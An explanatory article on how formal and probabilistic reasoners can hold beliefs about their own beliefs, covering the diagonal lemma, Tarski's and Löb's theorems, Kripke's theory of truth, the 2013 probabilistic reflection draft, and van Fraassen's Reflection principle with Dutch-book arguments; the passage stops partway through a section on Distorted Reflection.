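# Naturalistic reflection in formal logic: how a probabilistic reasoner can hold beliefs about its own beliefs

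## What does it mean for a reasoner to reflect on itself?

In formal logic, a system reflects when it reasons about its own beliefs, proofs or probability assignments. Two theorems of the 1930s limit such reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Alfred Tarski proved that the language of such a theory cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano and three colleagues found that the limits are less strict for probability than for truth, because a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function, with an error as small as one likes. The subject lies between mathematical logic and the theory of rational belief. Part of the motivation came from artificial intelligence research on how a machine could reason about changes to its own program.

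Nobody has the computing power to find the 10^100th digit of π, so a sensible person assigns a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value, even though the digit is fixed and not random (Yuan, 2016, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*). Suppose a reasoner gives 1/10 to the claim that the digit is 7. We can then ask questions about the reasoner itself, such as what probability it assigns to that claim, and whether about a tenth of the claims to which it gives 1/10 turn out to be true. To have a belief about the first question, the reasoner needs a probability for the sentence "I assign 1/10 to the claim that the digit is 7". Nothing so far ensures that this second probability is high, even though the reasoner has already assigned 1/10 to the claim.

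### Treating the self as part of the world

In *My Kind of Reflection*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects special rules for such questions. Examples of special rules would be a separate module that reads out stored numbers, or a ban on sentences about the reasoner. Reflection is naturalistic, in his sense, when an AI treats the transistors inside it just as it treats transistors in the environment. The reasoner can then treat "How well does my version of Occam's Razor work?" as an ordinary, though deep, question and use everything it knows to answer it, including its preference for simple explanations. Yudkowsky suspects that a correctly built program would not have to do anything special even while it considered rewriting the part of itself that performs induction.

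The obvious worry is circularity. Yudkowsky replies that an inductive reasoner can use induction to answer "Does induction work?", since that question is about what will happen on the next round, but that "because induction works" does not explain why it works. He holds that a loop of justification that passes through the meta-level differs from a circular argument, but he concedes that he has not formalised the difference. He therefore states a requirement without giving a logic that meets it. He also cautions against expecting too much of such a logic. If someone draws a map of a city from imagination and makes four copies, all five maps agree and all are wrong. Agreement between a reasoner's beliefs and its beliefs about those beliefs is likewise no evidence that it is right about anything else.

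The usual models of rational agents do not meet the demand, because they place the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Alexei, who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she acts on and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it. Unlike Alexei, Emmy has to think about herself, and the problem of how she could learn about a world that contains her is called naturalized induction.

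In March 2013 MIRI released a draft of Christiano's theorem, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, under the heading *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. The reflection is naturalistic in that the same function assigns probabilities to sentences about the reasoner's probabilities and to all other sentences. But the name is too strong, because the paper only adds a mathematical symbol to a language and doesn't model any physical process that computes the beliefs.

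### Languages, theories and models

A *language* is a stock of symbols with a grammar. Our language is that of arithmetic plus one symbol, H, where H(1) means "toss 1 of this coin lands heads". A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Our axioms are the usual ones of arithmetic plus "H(1) or H(2)". A *model* of the theory is a structure that gives every symbol a meaning and makes every axiom true. The examples below use three models. In the first, tosses 1 and 2 both land heads; in the second, only toss 1 does; in the third, only toss 2 does. All three contain the ordinary numbers and have tails from toss 3 onwards.

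A *completion* of a theory is a consistent extension of it that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. The set of all sentences true in a given model of the theory is a completion. The coin theory has many completions because it leaves H(1) open. By Gödel's first theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding either that statement or its negation gives a consistent theory, which has a completion, so the system also has more than one completion.

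*Quotation* lets a language of numbers refer to sentences. Suppose each symbol has a two-digit code, say 11 for "0" and 12 for "=". The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code 111211, and '0 = 0' is the numeral for that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox* point out that such quotation marks usually stand for terms that denote code numbers, so the sense in which the language refers to its sentences is delicate, though it is enough for what follows. P(φ), without quotation marks, is the probability that the reasoner actually assigns to the sentence φ. P('φ') is an expression inside the language, and a sentence such as P('φ') < 0.2 makes a claim, true or false, about that probability.

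### Three ways to represent a belief

For P('φ') to mean anything, the language needs a way to refer to the belief function. The simplest way is to add P as a primitive symbol, as Christiano's paper does. This allows sentences about probabilities, but extra requirements are needed to connect the symbol to the reasoner's actual probabilities. When Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), one reader objected that the draft never showed that the actual function was definable in the language, and that without this the requirements "lack teeth". The reader was right about definability, and also suspected that the theorem was trivial as stated, which turned out to be because of a misprint.

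A stricter way is to define the belief function with a formula in the language's existing vocabulary. The formula must be true of a pair of numbers exactly when the first codes a sentence and the second codes that sentence's probability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains why this can fail. In the framework of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, arithmetical sentences keep their ordinary meaning in every model, so each true one receives probability 1 and each false one 0. If an arithmetical formula defined the whole function, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Gaifman and Snir therefore require a formula only for the probabilities of elementary empirical sentences, such as H(3), which contain no arithmetical symbols except numerals. These probabilities determine all the others, even though no arithmetical formula defines the whole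 function.

One can also identify the beliefs with the output of a running program. Suppose a program prints a probability for each sentence on each day. The claim "on day 100 it prints a number below 0.2 for H(1)" then describes a finite computation, so the language of arithmetic can express it. The program can also have access to its own text through a technique called quining, which Demski and Garrabrant use to write an agent and a universe that refer to each other's source code. Logical inductors have beliefs of this kind, since they are computable processes that assign sentences prices that change over time. Yuan notes that they can reason about themselves because they are computable.

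Results about reflection differ in whether they represent a reasoner's beliefs with a program, a formula or a primitive symbol. Every program has a corresponding formula, because arithmetic can describe what the program does. But a formula may not correspond to any program that halts, and a primitive symbol may not correspond to a program or a formula. A theorem about a symbol is therefore not enough to show how to build a reasoner.

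### The diagonal lemma

Once a language has quotation, it also has self-reference, whether or not anyone wants it. The *diagonal lemma* says that for any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A('D').

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* uses a single mechanical operation, substitution, to construct a sentence D that is provably equivalent to the claim that D itself has the property A. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula produced by replacing the variable in the formula with code m by the numeral for n. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of sub(x, x)", let k be its code, and let D be B(k). Then D is the sentence "A holds of sub(k, k)", and sub(k, k) is the code of D itself. To prove the equivalence, the theory needs only enough arithmetic to carry out this calculation.

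MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Theorem* introduces the lemma with an English counterpart found by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine's sentence consists of the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation", written first inside quotation marks and then again without them. It attributes falsehood to itself without using a word like "this".

If A(x) is the formula P(x) < 0.3, the lemma gives a sentence W equivalent to P('W') < 0.3, a *probabilistic liar*. Yudkowsky's version in English is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." W is true if the reasoner assigns it 0.29 and false if the reasoner assigns it 0.3. A reasoner that knew its own probability exactly would therefore know whether W was true and would have to change that probability to 1 or 0. But W is false if its probability is 1 and true if its probability is 0, so the reasoner would be wrong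 again.

The construction depends on P taking a code number as its argument, because A(x) needs a place for the variable x. Logicians often treat probability as an operator instead, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does and has no place for a variable. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) is one of the works that treat probability as a predicate and allow the self-reference that follows. Self-reference is not harmful in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is merely false.

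### Coherent probabilities

An assignment of numbers to sentences counts as a probability only if it is *coherent*, meaning that there are nonnegative weights on models, summing to 1, such that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Suppose the model with two heads has weight 0.5, the model with heads only on toss 1 has weight 0.3, and the model with heads only on toss 2 has weight 0.2. Then P(H(1)) = 0.8, P(H(2)) = 0.7, and the probability that both land heads is 0.5. A reasoner that kept the 0.8 and the 0.7 but gave 0.4 to both landing heads would be incoherent, because it would also need weight 0.4 for heads on toss 1 alone and 0.3 for heads on toss 2 alone, which brings the total to 1.1.

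Yuan gives an equivalent definition that does not mention models:

- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
- P(φ) = P(ψ) if φ and ψ are logically equivalent.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Suppose P gives probability 1 to every sentence of a theory. Then P satisfies these conditions exactly when some probability measure over the theory's models yields P, a theorem that he credits, with some hesitation, to Gaifman. Any P that comes from such a measure clearly satisfies the conditions. To prove the converse, one builds a completion of the theory at random by listing all the sentences and adding each one or its negation in order, with the probability that P gives it conditional on what has already been added. With the numbers above, H(1) is added with probability 0.8, and H(2) is then added with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so both are added with probability 0.5, which is the probability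 P gives to their conjunction. Once every sentence has been considered, the resulting completion contains each φ with probability P(φ).

Coherence is a severe idealisation. A sentence that the theory proves is true in all its models, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability 1, however long the proof. Every digit of π can be calculated from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner that accepts those axioms must give the claim about the 10^100th digit probability 1 or 0, even though the sensible answer is 1/10. Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a standard for this kind of uncertainty.

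In another way coherence is too weak, because it lets a reasoner be badly wrong about itself. Add the symbol P to the coin language, and let P('H(1)') have the value 0.8 in the model with two heads and 0.1 in the other two. The reasoner still meets every condition of coherence and still gives H(1) a probability of 0.8, but it gives a probability of only 0.5 to the sentence P('H(1)') = 0.8, which correctly describes that belief.

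### Three principles with one name

Christiano's paper closes this gap with a condition on P, the *outer reflection principle*. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A reasoner that assigns 0.8 to H(1) must be certain that its probability for H(1) lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.8. This condition is "outer" because it describes the reasoner from outside. The *inner reflection principle* is the corresponding general claim, stated within the language, about the function that the symbol describes. Neither principle concerns whether the coin lands heads.

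Philosophers who speak of the reflection principle usually mean a norm that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, called *van Fraassen's Reflection* here, with a capital letter, to distinguish it from other kinds of reflection. It connects beliefs at different times. As Spohn (2023) restates it, your probabilities today, conditional on your having certain probabilities tomorrow, should equal those probabilities. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to give rain a probability of 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow should therefore give it 0.6 today. Spohn adds that the norm is well known to hold only under restrictions. Some are needed because a person who expects to forget what she had for dinner has no reason to doubt it now.

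In mathematical logic the phrase has a different meaning again, and *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) equates it with soundness. The *soundness schema* for a theory consists of one claim for each sentence φ:

Prov('φ') → φ,

where Prov('φ') says that the theory proves φ. If φ is 0 = 1, the claim amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, lists stronger versions. The uniform one covers all numbers at once: for every x, if the theory proves φ(x), then φ(x). The global one says in a single sentence that everything the theory proves is true, and to say it one must add a truth predicate as a new primitive symbol.

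This last version has a probabilistic analogue. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) studies probability functions that apply to sentences about those same functions, and considers a principle for expressing confidence in such a theory within the theory itself. The principle resembles global reflection, with "has probability 1" in place of "is true". But probability 1 does not entail truth, so one might hope that a theory could include the principle about itself without conflicting with Gödel's theorems.

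## Why can a formal system not certify its own truth or soundness?

That hope fails, for reasons that are easier to see in the older results about truth and proof. Suppose that the language of a consistent theory with enough arithmetic contained a formula True(x) that worked as a truth predicate. At the very least, the theory should prove

True('φ') ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of the language. Logicians call these equivalences *T-sentences*. The one for "snow is white" is the unremarkable claim that "snow is white" is true exactly if snow is white.

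Now apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬True(x), where ¬ means "not". It yields a sentence L, the *liar*, and the theory proves three things:

1. L ↔ ¬True('L'), by the diagonal lemma.
2. True('L') ↔ L, the T-sentence for L.
3. True('L') ↔ ¬True('L'), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction, so the theory is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma is a theorem and the step to line 3 is elementary logic, so we must reject the T-sentence for L. Therefore, no formula of the language satisfies all the T-sentences. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives Tarski's theorem in its semantic form: no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. The same three lines prove this if we replace "the theory proves that" with "it is true of the ordinary numbers that".

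As *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* notes, arithmetic can define partial truth predicates, each covering only sentences whose quantifiers switch between "for all" and "there is" at most a fixed number of times. A liar sentence built from such a predicate falls outside the class the predicate covers, so no contradiction follows.

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) shows that no test of form alone can rule out paradoxical sentences like L as meaningless. Suppose Jones's only remark about Watergate is "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Half of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are true and half are false, apart from one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, Nixon's extra assertion is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the extra assertion is false,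 so most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones is right. Both remarks are well formed, and they would have had ordinary truth values if Nixon had been a little more or less honest.

### Löb's theorem

Provability differs from truth in that arithmetic can define it. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program can check whether a given number codes a proof of a given sentence, and Prov(x) means that some number codes a proof of x. The difficulty comes when a theory has to prove that its own proofs lead only to truths. Write □φ for Prov('φ'). Three facts about □, the *derivability conditions*, are enough to show how little of this a theory can do:

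- D1: if the theory proves φ, then it proves □φ.
- D2: the theory proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: the theory proves □φ → □□φ.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, meets all three conditions. D1 holds because every proof of φ has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that the number codes such a proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can formalise this operation in general. Proving D3 requires formalising the argument for D1 inside PA, which the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimate takes about a dozen tedious pages.

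In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if such a theory proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. His proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists." Assume that C is true. Then, by what C says, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what C says. So C is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses provability instead of truth, and the result is a theorem rather than a paradox.

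Suppose that the theory proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → φ, gives a sentence S for which the theory proves each of the following lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □S → □□S, by D3.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → φ, from line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
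8. S, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □S, from line 8 by D1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

A theory proves □φ → φ, or "if φ is provable, then φ", for exactly those sentences φ that it already proves. One direction is trivial, because a conditional follows from its second half. A mathematician who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves an open conjecture about numbers, then the conjecture is true, even if she has no idea whether PA proves it. PA proves the same conditional only if it proves the conjecture.

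Löb's theorem began as the answer to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability can be proved. Since the theory proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1, so that □φ → φ amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent. If the theory proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent theory that meets the three conditions cannot prove its own consistency.

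Conversely, *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA proved □φ → φ but not φ. Then PA plus ¬φ would be consistent, and it would prove ¬□φ, which says that PA does not prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that PA plus ¬φ is consistent, so the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The proofs of the two theorems are so similar that *Theory Loeb*, a computer-checked version, gets from Gödel's to Löb's by replacing negation with "implies φ" throughout.

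A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that the theory is consistent. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem was a more serious problem for David Hilbert's plan to justify strong theories using weak ones. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker part of set theory can prove it either.

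### From truth to knowledge and belief

A reasoner's knowledge is neither truth nor provability, and one might expect it to escape both results. It does not have to satisfy the T-sentences, because plenty of truths are unknown. Let K(x) mean "the reasoner knows x", and ask only for two things. *Factivity* is the axiom K('φ') → φ for every φ, so that whatever is known is true. *Necessitation* is the rule that once the theory has proved φ, one may add K('φ') as a theorem. David Kaplan and Richard Montague found that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can have both. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence M equivalent to "the reasoner does not know M":

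1. M ↔ ¬K('M'), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K('M') → M, by Factivity.
3. ¬K('M'), because by lines 1 and 2 K('M') implies its own negation.
4. M, from lines 1 and 3.
5. K('M'), from line 4 by Necessitation.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The liar argument used a T-sentence in both directions. This argument keeps the direction from "known" to "true" and replaces the other with a rule that applies only to theorems. Provability satisfies that rule, since D1 is Necessitation, so Factivity fails for it, and Löb's theorem shows how badly.

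The sentence M in line 4 depends on Factivity, so the contradiction arises only if Necessitation also applies to consequences of Factivity. One can consistently hold that everything PA proves is true, as long as "proves" still refers to PA alone, not to PA plus this new belief. One can also treat knowledge as an operator, to which the diagonal lemma does not apply. Kripke warns that paradoxes can still arise in a language that generalises over propositions, given certain facts about what people believe.

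Theories of truth differ in which of the two requirements they drop. According to *Axioms for typefree subjective probability*, the family named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard gives up Factivity, and the family named after Kripke and Solomon Feferman gives up Necessitation. When "has probability 1" replaces "is true", the paper drops Factivity, because it seems natural to give probability 1 to the report of a simple observation, even though the report could be false. This doesn't work for a reasoner who follows *regularity*, the rule that only necessary truths get probability 1, because that rule restores Factivity and, with it, the contradiction.

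Even without Factivity, a theory cannot consistently prove the principle originally hoped for, that whatever it proves has probability 1. Suppose that a theory with the usual laws of probability and Necessitation proves □φ → P('φ') = 1 for every φ. Let N be a sentence equivalent to the negation of the principle's instance for N, so that N ↔ ¬(□N → P('N') = 1). The theory proves the instance, so it refutes N. By Necessitation, it then proves that ¬N has probability 1, and so that N has probability 0. From this and the instance it proves ¬□N, which says that the theory does not prove N. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the theory has now proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. A consistent theory can still use Necessitation to prove that each of its theorems has probability 1, once it has proved that theorem, but it cannot prove every instance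 of the principle in advance.

### Languages and theories in levels

Tarski's own solution was to separate the language that has a truth predicate from the language the predicate applies to. The base language L₀ has no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate True₁ for the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds True₂ for those of L₁, and so on. A liar sentence made with True₁ asserts that it is not true₁. It belongs to L₁, and True₁ applies only to sentences of L₀, so the assertion is correct and the sentence is true₂.

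This is consistent, but Kripke doubted that it describes how people use the word "true". Someone who says that all of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false would have to pick a level above all of those assertions, without knowing whether Nixon had been talking about the truthfulness of his aide John Dean or about what Dean had said of somebody else. And if Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, while Nixon says the same of Dean, each statement would need a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet we can often work out who is right. If Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true. A reasoner that wants to talk about all its own beliefs has the same problem, because whatever level it speaks at, its statement cannot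 cover the belief it is now expressing.

Theories can be stacked in the same way. Let PA₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for PA. PA₁ proves that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem allows this because "provable in PA" and "provable in PA₁" are different formulas, and PA₁ has no soundness schema for itself. Adding the soundness schema for PA₁ gives PA₂, and so on. A program can still list the axioms of the union of all these theories, so Gödel's theorem applies to the union too, and one can add its soundness schema. Alan Turing studied such *progressions* of theories in the 1930s, and Feferman extended this work in 1962. The progressions run through the *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity, up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, where the language can no longer describe the theory to be extended.

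Assuming that a theory is sound is stronger than assuming that it is consistent. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is itself consistent if PA is, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. So a theory can be consistent and still contain a false statement about proofs.

One way to justify the step from PA to its soundness is to add a predicate for arithmetical truth, with axioms that determine the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts (for example, a conjunction is true exactly when both halves are). One can then argue that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. This argument uses induction on the length of proofs, so the induction axioms must also cover formulas containing the new predicate. Without this extended induction, PA with the truth axioms proves no arithmetical sentence that PA alone cannot,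 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains.

In a progression of theories, each theory lacks a proof of its own soundness, and the person who adds that proof to form the next theory trusts the current one on grounds that it does not contain. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that anyone who claims to see with mathematical certainty that certain axioms are correct, and also claims that they contain all of mathematics, contradicts himself, because he also sees that they are consistent. The same limit applies to an agent that builds successors, since it can prove the soundness only of theories weaker than its own. In 1991 Feferman proposed gathering what one implicitly accepts in accepting PA into a single theory with one truth predicate, based on an idea of Kripke's, instead of a hierarchy of them.

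### Truth with gaps

Kripke kept one word "true" for the whole language and let it be undefined for some sentences. His construction imitates how a person might learn the word. At stage 0, "true" is undefined for every sentence, so no sentence of the form "φ is true" has a value. Sentences without the word already have their values. At each later stage, "true" holds of the sentences that were true one stage earlier and is false of those that were false. Compound sentences follow Kleene's strong three-valued logic. "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value. "Not φ" has a value only if φ does. A generalisation is true if all its instances are true and false if at least one is false.

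Here are the first stages for six sentences, with a dash for "no value":

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Snow is white | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | – | true | true |
| C: B is true | – | – | true |
| D: A is true or L is true | – | true | true |
| L: L is not true | – | – | – |
| U: U is true | – | – | – |

Once a sentence gains a value, it keeps that value, because under these rules extra information about "true" only fills gaps. After all the finite stages, we combine their results and continue. The language has a fixed set of sentences, so the process eventually reaches a stage where no new sentence gains a value. At that stage, which Kripke calls a *fixed point*, "φ is true" has the same status as φ for every φ. The language now contains its own truth predicate, in the sense that "true" holds of exactly its true sentences. For arithmetic,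 the process stops at the Church–Kleene ordinal.

Sentences with a value at this first fixed point are *grounded*, and L and U are not. If one starts by stipulating that U is true, or that it is false, the construction still works and ends in another fixed point, but L has no value at any fixed point. The construction also handles the quarrel between Nixon and Dean correctly, since the stage at which a sentence gets its value depends on the facts and not on a subscript. *How to express self-referential probability* extends the construction from truth to probability.

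### Are the gaps too costly?

In the 2013 draft that MIRI released, Christiano and his colleagues acknowledge that constructions that leave some sentences undefined avoid the liar paradox, but call them "somewhat unsatisfying". They object that these languages have no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. For anyone interested in self-reference, the undefined sentences include far more than pathological cases. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a commentary on the draft, also emphasizes this second objection.

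The language cannot contain the missing predicate Gap(x), which would be true of exactly the sentences without a value and false of all others. If it did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence R equivalent to "R is not true, or R has no value", and every case would lead to a contradiction. If R has no value, the second half is true, so R is true and has a value. If R is true, both halves are false, so R is false. If R is false, the first half is true, so R is true.

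Kripke's rules also support the complaint about ordinary claims. "Every sentence is either true or not true" has no truth value, because its instance for L has none. Or suppose a reasoner asserts many truths and then adds, "Everything I assert is true." This claim covers itself, so it would have to be true before it could become true, and it never gets a value in the first fixed point. If one of the reasoner's other assertions were false, the claim would be false. Such a claim can therefore turn out false but never true, which is awkward for a reasoner that wants to vouch for its own reliability.

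A Kripkean can answer much of this. On Kripke's account, "undefined" is the status of a sentence that fails to express a proposition, much as a division by zero fails to name a number, and not a third truth value. Nobody should expect a theory to assign truth to such sentences, and logic stays classical for the rest. If the worry is the loss of general laws, one can change the rules for compound sentences. Bas van Fraassen's *supervaluations* count a sentence as true if it is true under every way of filling the gaps. All theorems of classical logic are then true, and so is "no sentence is true together with its negation" if one considers only consistent ways of filling the gaps. However, "φ or ψ" can then be true when neither φ nor ψ is.

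One can *close off* one of Kripke's fixed points by declaring "true" to be false of every sentence that lacks a value. The language then becomes classical, and one can assert in it that the liar sentence L is not true. But that assertion is L itself, so L holds even though "true" does not apply to it. The real truth predicate for the closed-off language must therefore belong to another language. Kripke admits that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. He defends his model by saying that it describes the language of people who have not yet thought about how "true" works, and that notions like "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to philosophers who have.

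That seems fair as an account of everyday speech, since people can argue about Nixon and Dean without the word "ungrounded". It helps less with the problem Christiano and his colleagues were working on, because they wanted a language that a reasoner could use to talk about its own reasoning. Such a reasoner has already begun to ask which of its sentences have settled values.

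## Must a rational agent know its own probabilities exactly?

A probabilistic reasoner can give every sentence a probability between 0 and 1, even a liar sentence. But it then also needs beliefs about those probabilities, and it is not obvious how accurate these beliefs must be. Many philosophers have held that a rational person knows her own *credences* (subjective probabilities) exactly.

### Introspection, Miller's principle and Reflection

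The plainest demand is *introspection*: if your credence in A is t, you are certain that it is t. In symbols,

if P(A) = t, then P(P(A) = t) = 1.

The inner P has no quotation marks here, because philosophers usually apply credences to propositions and not to the codes of sentences.

*Miller's principle* asks you to defer to your own credences:

P(A | P(A) = x) = x,

where the bar means "given that". On the supposition that your credence in rain is 0.7, you should give rain 0.7. An introspective person obeys this automatically, since she gives a positive probability to only one value of x, the correct one. But one can obey the principle without being introspective, as Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, notes. Suppose someone gives rain 0.5 but thinks it equally likely that her credence is 0.4 or 0.6. She can still follow Miller's principle, because the average of 0.4 and 0.6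 is 0.5.

Van Fraassen's Reflection, by which today's credence should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, has the same form. With P₀ for today and P₁ for tomorrow, it says

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes a woman who violates this. Today she gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads. She knows that if it lands heads, she will learn this and become certain, and that if it lands tails, she will fail to react and stay at 0.5. Her expected credence in heads tomorrow is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her credence today is 0.5.

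Some of the appeal of these demands comes from a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. "It will rain, and I do not believe that it will rain" could be true of someone, yet it seems that no one could sensibly believe it. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) shows that Miller's principle puts a similar limit on degrees of belief. Anyone who obeys the principle gives "A, and my credence in A is x" a probability of at most x. For example, she can be at most 20% sure of "It will rain, and my credence in rain is 0.2."

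### Betting against tomorrow's self

The usual argument for Reflection is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person accepts as fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. A bookie can make one against the woman with the coin. Today he pays her $0.50 for a ticket on which she must pay $1 if the coin lands heads. If her price for such a ticket is $1 tomorrow, he does nothing. If it is still $0.50, he sells her two at that price. She loses $0.50 either way, because after heads she has received $0.50 and must pay $1, and after tails she has received $0.50 and spent $1 on two worthless tickets.

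Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general recipe. Let n be P₀(A | P₁(A) = r), let d be today's probability that tomorrow's credence in A will be r, and suppose that r is greater than n. (If it is smaller, the bookie takes the other side of every bet.) The bookie makes the first two bets today and the third tomorrow, and only if the credence is then r. His winnings are as follows:

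| | Credence becomes r, A true | Credence becomes r, A false | Credence does not become r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, on A | 1 − n | −n | 0 |
| Bet 2, on the credence | −(1 − d)(r − n) | −(1 − d)(r − n) | d(r − n) |
| Bet 3, against A | r − 1 | r | no bet |
| Total | d(r − n) | d(r − n) | d(r − n) |

Bet 1 is fair by today's conditional credence, bet 2 by today's credence about tomorrow, and bet 3 by tomorrow's credence in A. An agent is safe only if r equals n.

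A bookie can win money even from sensible people. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone will slip you the drug tonight. Reflection requires you to be 99% confident that you can fly, supposing that you will be 99% confident of it tomorrow. You would be foolish to comply, but if you refuse, the bookie can use the recipe to win about 50 cents from you for every $1 ticket.

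Ulysses is in a similar position. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but expects that while he hears the sirens he will think it leads to happiness. Van Fraassen defends Reflection against such cases. He no longer relies on Dutch books, because he came to think they rest on too simple a theory of decision. His example is a weather forecaster who, in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster's own procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. We can see that these procedures are clearly defective without considering any bets. In general, van Fraassen says, your present opinion should lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to have.

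Van Fraassen has a two-part reply to the case of Ulysses. Ulysses under the spell may have no opinions at all, just as people who talk in their sleep or repeat what a torturer dictates are not expressing opinions. Reflection then does not apply. Or he may still be in control of his mind, in which case he should commit himself now to changing it only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for five years. He argues that she should resolve to take care rather than calmly predict her conversion.

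However, resolving to do something is different from predicting that one will do it. Van Fraassen also imagines proposing marriage and hearing the woman reply that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage. He finds it odd to treat one's own intention as evidence. A naturalistic reasoner has to do this, because it treats its future self as another part of the world. If resolutions like the scientist's often fail, she has reason to expect that hers may fail too, but Reflection gives her no good way to take this into account.

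Briggs's proposed repair, *Qualified Reflection*, imposes the equation only on people who are certain that they will *conditionalise* and that whatever they take as evidence will be true. To conditionalise is to make your new credence in A equal to your old credence in A given the evidence. You cannot be certain that you will do this if LSQ acts directly on the belief about flying, and you cannot be certain that your evidence will be true if LSQ works by making you hallucinate it.

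Few people are entirely certain of either, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else, *Distorted Reflection*, which subtracts the expected error:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

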